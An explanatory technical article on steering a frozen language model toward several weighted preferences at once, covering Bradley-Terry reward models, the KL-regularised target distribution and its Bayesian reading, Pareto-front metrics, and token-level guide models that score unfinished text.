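# Fine-tuning for several preferences with separate reward models and a frozen language model

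## What it means to tune a language model without changing it

Multi-objective test-time alignment methods steer a language model towards several preferences at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, without changing the model. Separate reward models learn these preferences from people's choices between answers. As the language model generates text, the reward models adjust the probability of each possible next word. The user decides how much each preference counts and can change this from one question to the next.

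A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (there are 50,257 in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The program draws one token from it, adds the token to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. If something outside the model raises the second token's probability to 0.8, the answer becomes twice as likely, though the model itself is unchanged. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines test-time alignment as modifying a frozen base model's next-token distributions during generation, which changes the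 distribution over complete answers.

"Fine-tuning" ordinarily means further training of a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Here it means changing the output distribution while leaving the parameters of the base model, written π_base, as they were. As Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) explain in *GenARM*, the base model has typically already gone through supervised training on good example answers. "Frozen" means that its parameters stay fixed after that training.

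### From comparisons to a reward

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of the idea to pretrained language models. The researchers tried asking people for scores instead, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests, though they are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

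With labels like that, it makes sense to predict the probability of a choice and not a verdict. The Bradley-Terry model does this. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%.

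Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so a neural network has to estimate them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss, which training minimises on average over the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with y_w the response that the person preferred and y_l the other one. If the network puts the preferred response two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If it puts that response two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, so the pairs it ranks wrongly dominate the training.

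The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding five points to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes none of its predictions. The zero point of a reward is therefore arbitrary, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1.

With several objectives, each has its own reward model. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes the Bradley-Terry formula separately for every objective i, with its own reward r_i. The same pair of answers can then carry opposite labels. For example, a detailed reply to a dangerous question may win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness.

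### The usual training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe, takes a copy π of the base model and trains it to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] over responses y drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. If a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the base model, with rewards of 1 and 0, then raising the probability of the better answer to 90% increases the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and gives a KL divergence of 0.37. With β = 1, the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.04, so the change is clearly worthwhile. A smaller β therefore allows the trained model to move further from the base model in exchange for higher reward.

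Training penalises movement away from the base model partly because the reward model was trained on the base model's outputs, and its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different. Rafailov and colleagues add that this KL penalty keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the human judges rated only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

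Standard fine-tuning optimizes this objective by changing the weights. Each step computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective, then adjusts the parameters accordingly. The weights start at Φ₀ and end at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) stress in *LoRA*, the update ΔΦ has as many entries as the model itself. Many of those entries may be practically zero. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven training algorithms and ten models, and finds that reinforcement learning effectively changes only a small part of the network, in some cases as little as 5% of the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning makes much denser changes. Even a sparse update has to be found through training, and it is specific to the reward used in that training.

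The objective also has an exact theoretical solution, a reweighted version of π_base, so we can aim for the same result while keeping the language model frozen.

### Why several objectives multiply the cost

With k objectives, the user supplies a preference vector α = (α₁, …, α_k), whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The single reward in the objective becomes the weighted sum α₁r₁ + … + α_k r_k. With α = (0.75, 0.25), helpfulness counts three times as much as harmlessness in this sum. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that such a weighting does not guarantee behaviour that the user would describe the same way.

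The obvious approach is to train a model for each preference vector. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, call this the costly baseline because small changes in the weighting can change the best model a lot, so the grid of vectors has to be fine. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Each vector requires a training run and a separate model to store and serve. A copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes up about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred copies need about 35 terabytes.

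Kim and colleagues prove that a small portfolio of models can contain a near-optimal one for every weighting of the objectives, and they search for such a portfolio without training a model at every point on the grid. Their upper bound on the portfolio's size still grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Tuning one copy per objective and combining the copies on demand requires less training. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that this scales better because there are usually fewer than five objectives, while the number of preference vectors that users might want has no limit. One can average the copies' weights into a single model, as Rame and colleagues do, or keep the copies separate and mix their predictions at every token, as Shi and colleagues do, which requires holding several models in memory. Both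 methods still train the large model k times. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) point out in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* that copies tuned for conflicting objectives can diverge so much that averaging their weights produces a model that does poorly on all of the objectives.

Retraining does not have to take a separate run for each preference vector, though. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a single model that reads the preference vector in its prompt, as percentages. Each training step samples a vector and scores the response by the sum of the rewards under those weights, so one run covers every weighting. This considerably weakens the argument for freezing the base model to save compute on each preference vector. The remaining reasons to freeze it are more practical. The model may be too large for the user to train even once, its owner may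 not release the weights, or a new objective may turn up after training.

### Where the learning goes instead

Something still has to learn the preferences. If the base parameters are off limits, there are three other places for the learning to go.

The most important method here is to use a separate guide, a reward model that runs beside the frozen base model and adjusts its next-token distribution. Xu and colleagues train an autoregressive reward model (ARM), which is built like a language model and scores a response by summing the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens. The guide can be much smaller than the base model. In their experiments, a guide with 7 billion parameters steers a base model with 70 billion. Training the guide takes less compute than training the large model, but the method still requires training. Chen and colleagues call their method training-free, but it also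 relies on a reward model for each objective, and these must be trained beforehand.

The second option is to add an adapter. In LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, a weight matrix W₀ stays fixed while training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. For GPT-3, one such adapter can take up 35 megabytes, so a hundred of them plus the shared model fit in about 354 gigabytes. Whether this leaves the model unchanged depends partly on whether "the model" means the original weights on disk, which stay the same, or the network that produces the text, which now includes the adapter.

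Alternatively, a second model can rewrite the base model's answers. MetaAligner takes the question, the base model's draft and a written description of the objectives to improve, and produces a revised answer. It doesn't need the base model's weights or token probabilities, so Yang and colleagues could apply it to closed models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-Sonnet. A guide that works token by token could not steer these models from their text alone. However, MetaAligner's users name objectives without setting numerical weights for them, so it is a poor fit for anyone who wants 70% of one objective and 30% of another.

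Either each objective has its own guide, as in GenARM, or a single guide takes the preference vector as an input, as in *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026). The table compares both arrangements, for k objectives, with the methods that tune copies of the base model.

| Family | Example | Trained beforehand | Run at generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned copies, merged | Rame and colleagues | k copies of the base model | 1 merged model |
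| Tuned copies, mixed | Shi and colleagues | k copies of the base model | k tuned copies |
| One guide per objective | Xu and colleagues | k guides | base model and k guides |
| One guide for all | Lin and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | 1 guide | base model and 1 guide |

Adapters can appear in more than one of these rows, because both a tuned copy and a guide can be an adapter on top of an existing model. The methods in the last two rows need less training but more compute during generation, because at least two models must run for every token. Merged copies take no more compute to run than the original model.

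### Measuring a trade-off

To compare such systems, researchers run each one on the same test prompts under a range of preference vectors and score the answers on every objective. The average scores for each vector give one point, such as (3, 1) for a helpfulness reward of 3 and a harmlessness reward of 1. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto front, along which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In practice, this is only the best front a given procedure has found. Rame and colleagues note that the true front is unknown, since better data or a better algorithm could always push the known one outwards.

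Hypervolume (HV) reduces a front to a single number, the size of the region that its points dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. For example, with the reference point at (0, 0), the rewards (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) each cover a rectangle stretching back to the origin. The rectangles overlap, so adding their areas would count parts of the region more than once. Dividing the region into horizontal strips avoids this. The region is 3 wide between heights 0 and 1, 2 wide between 1 and 2, and 1 wide between 2 and 3, so the HV is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A fourth point at (2, 1) would add nothing, because (3, 1) and (2, 2) both dominate it.

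The HV depends heavily on the reference point. Moving it to (−1, −1) gives the same three results an HV of 13. HVs are comparable only when the task, the reward models and the reference point are the same. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better in their results.

HV also doesn't measure whether users got what they asked for. Mean inner product (MIP) is meant to do this. For each preference vector, it multiplies each weight by the reward obtained on that objective and adds up the products, then averages these sums over all the vectors. Suppose the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) produce the points (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), respectively. The inner products are 3, 2 and 3, so the MIP is about 2.67. If the system instead gives the harmless answers to the user who wanted helpful ones, and vice versa, the HV is still 6 because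 the three points are the same, but the MIP falls to 1.33.

In a safety test by Lin and colleagues, which used 11 preference vectors over helpfulness and harmlessness, separately trained guides had a higher HV than tuned copies mixed at each token (99.34 against 89.96) but a lower MIP (0.80 against 2.15). The guides would have looked better on HV alone, though they followed the requested weights less well.

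MIP has a weakness because the zero point of the Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. Since the weights sum to 1, adding one point to every reward raises the MIP by exactly one without changing any answers. An MIP of 2.15 is therefore not meaningful by itself, but a gap in MIP between two methods is meaningful if the same reward models scored both.

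## Defining the target distribution with the base model as prior

Standard fine-tuning looks for the distribution over answers that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. For any given prompt x there is exactly one such distribution, and a short formula describes it:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The target distribution multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

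### Deriving the formula

With the prompt fixed, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_base(y)].

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, maximises it with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual tool for optimising under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so a little extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating J with respect to π(y) gives that worth, which has to equal some constant c for every answer:

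r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_base(y)] − β = c.

Solving for the logarithm gives

log[π(y)/π_base(y)] = r(y)/β − (c + β)/β.

Taking the exponential of both sides gives π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · constant. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the constant is 1/Z, which yields the formula above.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a shorter proof, which also measures how far any other distribution falls short. According to the formula, log π*(y) = log π_base(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

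KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_base) − (expected reward)/β + log Z,

and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the objective for any other distribution is lower by β times its KL divergence from π*. Maximising reward with a penalty for diverging from the base model is therefore equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the target.

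Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the user weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally. The combined reward for each answer is then the average of its two rewards.

| Answer | Base probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
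| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

At β = 1, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for B and 0.1 × 1.65 = 0.16 for C. Their sum, Z, is 1.58, and dividing each product by Z gives the sixth column. At β = 0.25, every reward counts four times as much, so the factors become 1, 54.6 and 7.4, and B gets about 92% of the probability.

At β = 1, always giving B, the response with the highest reward, scores worse than leaving the base model unchanged. It has a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.20, while the base model scores 0.35 and the target scores 0.46. At β = 0.25, the penalty for always giving B falls to 0.30, and its total of 0.70 is close to the best possible, 0.72.

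### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the target has this form, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, and π* as the posterior.

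This is an actual use of Bayes' rule only if exp(r/β) is the probability of something. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O, called optimality, and define P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β), although their own derivation sets β to 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting the highest reward from all of them meets this condition without changing the target distribution, because Z changes by the same factor. In the example, the combined rewards become −1, 0 and −0.5, and at β = 1 the probabilities of O = 1 are 0.37 for A, 1 for B and 0.61 for C. Bayes' rule then gives 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, as before.

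With three answers, anyone can compute the posterior by hand. With a real language model this is hopeless, because Z is a sum over all possible responses, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of just 20 tokens. Variational inference is a standard way round such sums. It takes a distribution π that is easy to work with and adjusts it until it is close to the posterior. The derivation begins with the overall probability of O = 1 and inserts π:

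log P(O = 1) = log Σ_y π(y) · [π_base(y) P(O = 1 | y)/π(y)].

This is the logarithm of an average taken under π. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

log P(O = 1) ≥ Σ_y π(y) log[π_base(y) P(O = 1 | y)/π(y)] = (expected reward)/β − KL(π ‖ π_base).

The right-hand side multiplied by β is the fine-tuning objective. The two sides differ by KL(π ‖ π*), so raising the objective reduces this difference. Korbak and colleagues conclude that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is variational inference on this posterior.

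In this reading, the KL penalty brings the prior into the objective. Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty, the output would collapse onto the highest-scoring answer even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the prior, every answer the base model might give keeps some probability.

### Separating the target from the way to reach it

Korbak and colleagues divide the work into modelling, which means deciding which distribution over answers we want, and inference, which means producing answers from that distribution or something close to it. Reinforcement learning does the inference by changing the parameters of a copy of the base model. Another option is to leave the base model alone and change how the program draws text from it, for example by discarding unacceptable answers and drawing again. Both methods can target the same π*. The base model can stay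 frozen because the definition of π* doesn't require changing any parameters.

The separation also helps to diagnose failures, since a system may have the wrong target or fail to match the right one. Dymetman gives a small example of the second failure. There are 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and the reward is 1 for the nine in which the first and last tokens match. The model being trained predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot represent the rule. At β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on a single sequence. The exact target spreads its probability over all nine, with about 49% on six sequences to which the trained model gave almost none.

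Something similar happened when Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2 with a KL penalty and a reward for very positive text in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples. With a reward of 1 or 0, the target distribution keeps GPT-2's relative probabilities for the rewarded texts. Unless GPT-2 already favoured this sentence as heavily among its positive texts, the trained model did not match the target.

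Sometimes, though, the target itself is too narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings, including a weak penalty, the target tends to concentrate its probability. The argument that the KL penalty preserves variety therefore holds only when β is large enough. In the example, B already has 92% of the probability at β = 0.25. Equal rewards do not restore variety either. Answers B and C are equally harmless, but with harmlessness as the only objective, B stays three times as likely as C at every β. In both cases, better inference would only reproduce the narrow target more faithfully.

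### Targets from classifiers

A target does not have to come from a reward model. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a text has some attribute, such as a formal tone. Bayes' rule then gives

P(text | attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text) · P(text),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the base model supplies P(text). If the base model gives two replies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier rates them 10% and 90% likely to be formal, the products are 0.08 and 0.18. After rescaling, the second reply has a probability of 69%.

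This approach is older than the Bayesian reading of reward maximisation. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) combined a pretrained language model with attribute classifiers without training the language model further. Some of the classifiers were a single layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) applied Bayes' rule at each token, which requires a classifier that works on unfinished text.

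Both kinds of target fit one formula. If the reward is log P(attribute | text) and β is 1, then exp(r/β) is the classifier's probability. The formula also covers strict rules, such as Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never use a curse word. Multiplying the base probability by 0 for texts with a curse word and by 1 for all others removes the unwanted texts and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest.

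### Targets from averages

Some requirements apply to a model's outputs as a whole, so no single output can meet or violate them. For example, Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and they wanted half to be.

They describe such requirements with features. A feature φ_i(y) is a number computed from the text, for example 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if not, and the user states the average that each feature should have. Many distributions have the right averages, so Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. When the requirements are about averages, this has the form

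p(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λ_kφ_k(y)),

or base × exp(λ·φ) for short. To find the numbers λ, they draw a large batch of texts from the base model and give each text the weight exp(λ·φ). They then adjust λ until the weighted averages match the requested ones. None of this changes the language model.

The base model writes 92.6 biographies of men for every 7.4 of women, so each biography of a woman needs a factor of 92.6/7.4, or about 12.5, to balance the two groups. λ is the natural logarithm of this factor, about 2.53. Applying a fixed factor to each text therefore meets a requirement about the whole collection.

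A reward could equally have produced that factor. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives both the reward-maximising target and the solution for required averages from one equation, with λ = 1/β when there is a single reward. A reward of 1 for every biography of a woman, with β = 0.40, therefore defines the same target as requiring 50% of biographies to be of women. The user specifies a β in the first case and a percentage in the second, which is much easier to understand.

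A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the base model. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman calculates the β that makes 90% of outputs pass a yes-or-no check. It is 0.23 if 10% of the base model's outputs pass and 0.45 if half do. If 90% already pass, β is infinite, which leaves the base model unchanged. Setting a target pass rate requires estimating the base model's pass rate first, whereas β can be put into the objective directly.

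Khalifa and colleagues trained a copy of the model to approximate their target, and the share of women rose from 7.4% to about 36%. Most of the shortfall from 50% probably comes from inference, but some may come from the target itself, because they stopped adjusting λ once the squared error in the averages fell below 0.01, which would allow a target average as low as 40%. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, used targets of the same form, including one for biographies of scientists, half of them women. They drew candidate texts from a model and rejected some of them. By rejecting more candidates, they could bring the output as close to the target as they liked.

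### Several objectives as a product of factors

With k objectives, the reward in the formula is the weighted sum α₁r₁ + … + α_k r_k. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the target becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(α₁r₁(x, y)/β) · … · exp(α_k r_k(x, y)/β).

Each objective multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor. In the three-answer example at β = 1, helpfulness multiplies the probability of A by 2.72 and harmlessness divides it by 2.72, so the factors cancel. B gets a factor of 1.65 from each objective. C gets a factor of 1 from helpfulness and 1.65 from harmlessness. Each λ_i in the formula for averages corresponds to α_i/β here, so the preference vector sets the balance between the objectives and β sets their overall strength.

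The factors can come from very different sources. In *Mix and Match*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) added weighted scores for fluency, an attribute such as positive sentiment, and closeness to an original text. On the probability scale, this sum is a product of experts, with one factor from each component. They could add or remove a component without fine-tuning the others, but they had to set the weights themselves.

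As arithmetic, the product needs no assumption about how the objectives relate to one another. An assumption comes in when we read the factors as likelihoods, so that their product is the probability that an answer is good in every respect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, state it explicitly. Once the prompt and the answer are fixed, whether a judge finds the answer good on one property must be independent of the verdicts on the other properties. In symbols, with G_i for "good on property i",

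P(G₁, …, G_k | x, y) = P(G₁ | x, y) · … · P(G_k | x, y).

The independence assumption only concerns verdicts on the same answer, so helpful answers may still tend to be more harmful than unhelpful ones. The assumption can easily fail. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of a good verdict on each of two properties. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of two good verdicts is 25%. If they always agree, perhaps because both depend on whether the judge likes long answers, the chance is 50%, but multiplying the two probabilities still gives 25% because it counts the same evidence twice.

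Another problem with reading Bradley-Terry rewards this way is that a very high score on one property can make up for a poor score on another, because the factors in the product have no upper limit. Wang and colleagues define a good answer as one that a person would prefer to some reference answer. If the answer's reward is d points above the reference's, the probability of this is σ(d), but the factor in the product, with β and the weight both set to 1, is exp(d), which is the odds. For example, Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties with one that beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The products of the odds are both 81, so the two answers tie on raw rewards. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, which favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8.

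Wang and colleagues therefore use log σ(d) as the reward in place of d. If the independence assumption holds, the sum of these rewards is the log probability that the answer is good on every property. This changes if the rewards are weighted. With two weights of 0.5 and β = 1, each probability enters the product as its square root, so the product is no longer the probability that the answer is good on both properties. Setting β to 0.5 fixes this, but no single β can when the weights are unequal.

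A drawback of the raw sum is that helpfulness can offset harm. In the three-answer example, A is by far the most harmful answer, yet it keeps 38% of the probability at β = 1. With harmlessness as the only objective, it would have 7%.

### How far the Bayesian reading holds

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the posterior expresses beliefs about something unknown, given something observed. In the target distribution, B's 52% is the share of the time that the system should give B, not a 52% belief that B is the best answer. O = 1 is stipulated rather than observed, and its probability is chosen to make the formula hold.

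*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) gives a method for updating a prior without a likelihood, using a loss that measures how bad each option is. The update multiplies the prior by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive learning rate. If the loss is the negative reward and η = 1/β, this is the formula for π*. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that the result is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise they call it a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing at random among options that does not represent beliefs about what is true.

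The optimality event technically passes this test because it supplies a likelihood. But anyone can invent an event to match the reward, so passing is little evidence that the target is a good one. Wang and colleagues' version is more meaningful because it uses a real event, whether a person would prefer an answer to the reference. Researchers can compare the predicted probabilities with people's actual choices.

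Choosing β is a more practical difficulty. An ordinary likelihood has its own scale, so there is no β to set. Here, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 cuts the probability of O = 1 for answer A from 37% to 2%, and no observation could be used to determine which figure is right. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that anyone who departs from ordinary Bayesian inference has to calibrate this scale separately. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on settings like β.

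The scale can be inferred with more data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) infers it from how well the updated distribution predicts held-out observations. Doing the same for a language model would require a sample of answers in the proportions that users want, which preference pairs do not provide. So in the methods here, β is chosen rather than inferred. The formula also ignores any uncertainty about the reward.

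However the prior is interpreted, an answer with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under the target, because zero times any factor is zero. Exact zeros are rare, since language models usually give every token some probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. For an answer with a base probability of 10⁻³⁰ to become as likely as one that the base model gives almost every time, its reward must be about 69β higher. At β = 0.25 that is about 17 points, and a lead of one point already means that people prefer the answer 73% of the time. Rewards can therefore raise the probability of answers that the base model might plausibly have given, but they are a poor way to get answers that it would practically never give.

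## Training a preference model that can score unfinished text

The target distribution covers complete answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To follow the target, the program has to adjust the probability of each possible next token by the right amount before the rest of the answer exists. An ordinary reward model is little help here because it is trained only on comparisons of finished answers.

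### The exact rule for the next token

Call the prompt and the tokens written so far the prefix, s, and let v be a candidate for the next token. The target probability of v is the total target probability of all answers that begin with s and v, divided by the total for all answers that begin with s. Each answer's target probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β). The base probability is itself a product of the probabilities of the prefix, of v, and of the remaining tokens. The prefix's probability appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

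π*(v | s) = π_base(v | s) · E[exp(r/β) | s, v] / E[exp(r/β) | s].

Here E[exp(r/β) | s, v] is the average of exp(r/β) over the complete answers the base model would write if it continued from s and v. The rule multiplies each token's base probability by this average, then divides by the denominator, which is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule by working backwards from the last token, and credits it to earlier papers.

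Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real language model because there are too many possible completions. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it, and some estimate a slightly different quantity.

Suppose an answer can begin with token *a* or token *b*, each with a base probability of 0.5. After *a*, exp(r/β) is 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. After *b*, it is always 2. The expected value of exp(r/β) is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 after *a* and 2 after *b*, so the exact probability of *a* is 1.9/(1.9 + 2), or about 0.49.

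Averaging the reward before taking the exponential underestimates the factor, by Jensen's inequality, unless every completion has the same reward, as after *b*. After *a*, r/β is 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) with a chance of 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its average is 0.23. The exponential of 0.23 is 1.26, which makes the probability of *a* 1.26/3.26, or 0.39.

The shortcut undervalues *a* because it assumes that the base model will write the rest of the answer without steering. Steering continues after *a*, which raises the probability of the good ending from 10% under the base model to 1/1.9, or 53%, under the target.

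Small values of β make the error worse. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which one branch always has a reward of 0.1, while the other has a reward of 1 with 5% probability and otherwise 0. If the base model is equally likely to take either branch, then at β = 0.1 the exact rule takes the second branch 99.8% of the time and the shortcut takes it only 38% of the time. As β approaches zero, the average reward approaches 0.1 under the shortcut and 1 under the exact rule.

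### Treating a prefix as a finished answer

The simplest estimate requires no new training. ARGS, a method published by Khanov and colleagues in 2024, gives an ordinary reward model the unfinished answer plus a candidate token and uses the resulting score. Xu and colleagues explain that this is inaccurate because the reward model was trained only on complete responses. Its loss does not determine what score a fragment should get. For example, "It depends on" is useless as a complete answer but may be the start of a very good one.

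In their comparison, GPT-4 judged answers to 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS won against direct preference optimization (DPO) 24% of the time and lost 71% of the time. DPO fine-tunes the language model itself on preference pairs. In a separate test, ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer.

One could instead let the base model finish the answer after each candidate token and score the results. This directly estimates the average in the exact rule, but it is slow. Transfer-Q, another method in the comparison, tried ten candidates at each step and took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS. Even then, it continued each candidate for only 20 tokens, so the reward model was still mostly scoring fragments. Transfer-Q lost to DPO 64% of the time.

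### Predicting how the answer will turn out

A model can learn to make this prediction from examples. FUDGE, the early method of Yang and Klein, takes a text with a known label, such as formal or informal, and cuts it after every token. Each of these prefixes becomes a training example with the label of the full text. The usual loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −o log p(s) − (1 − o) log(1 − p(s)),

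where o is 1 if the finished text has the attribute and 0 if not, and p(s) is the prediction from the prefix. If 30 out of 100 completions of a prefix have the attribute, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.3. That is exactly the average we need for a target built from a classifier, where the attribute's probability takes the place of exp(r/β). FUDGE therefore avoids the shortcut's error, at least for targets of this kind.

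Yang and Klein tested the method on rhyming couplets. They sampled 10 million texts from GPT2-Medium and trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and whether the line ends a sentence. They then had the system complete the couplets that close Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for GPT-2 alone. But the text was less fluent, and an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

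With a general reward in place of a yes-or-no label, the obvious extension is regression. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a value function V on answers that the base model writes, using the loss

loss = ½ Σ_t (V(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y))²,

where y_≤t is the answer up to token t. Squared error is lowest when V equals the average reward over the completions. The program then multiplies each token's base probability by exp(V/β), which is the shortcut in the *a*/*b* example. It is the exact solution to a different objective, one that treats each token separately and assumes that the base model will write everything after it. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole answers.

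A second loss, called CD-Q, sets the training target for a prefix to the average of V over the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The target is the actual reward only when the answer is finished, so information about the reward spreads backwards from the end of the answer. CD-Q can train on existing answers from any source, but it requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

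On 1,500 test pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer 71% of the time, while the two value functions trained with it did so only about 63% of the time. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data caused the lower accuracy. Using the value functions to steer generation token by token improved helpfulness and harmlessness little, but using them to choose between longer blocks of text worked much better.

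Zhou and colleagues fix the averaging problem by predicting the whole distribution of rewards. Their network divides the range of possible rewards into bins and gives each bin a probability. The loss is the negative log of the probability given to the bin that contains the observed reward. The program can then calculate the expected value of exp(r/β) directly from the predicted distribution. Training doesn't use β, so the user can change it without retraining the guide.

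The training data comes from a loop, and two rounds were enough. In each round, the guided system writes the first part of an answer, the base model finishes it, and the reward for the finished answer becomes the label for every prefix from the point where the base model took over. Because the guided system writes the openings, the network is trained on the kinds of prefixes it will have to score in use, including some that the base model would seldom produce.

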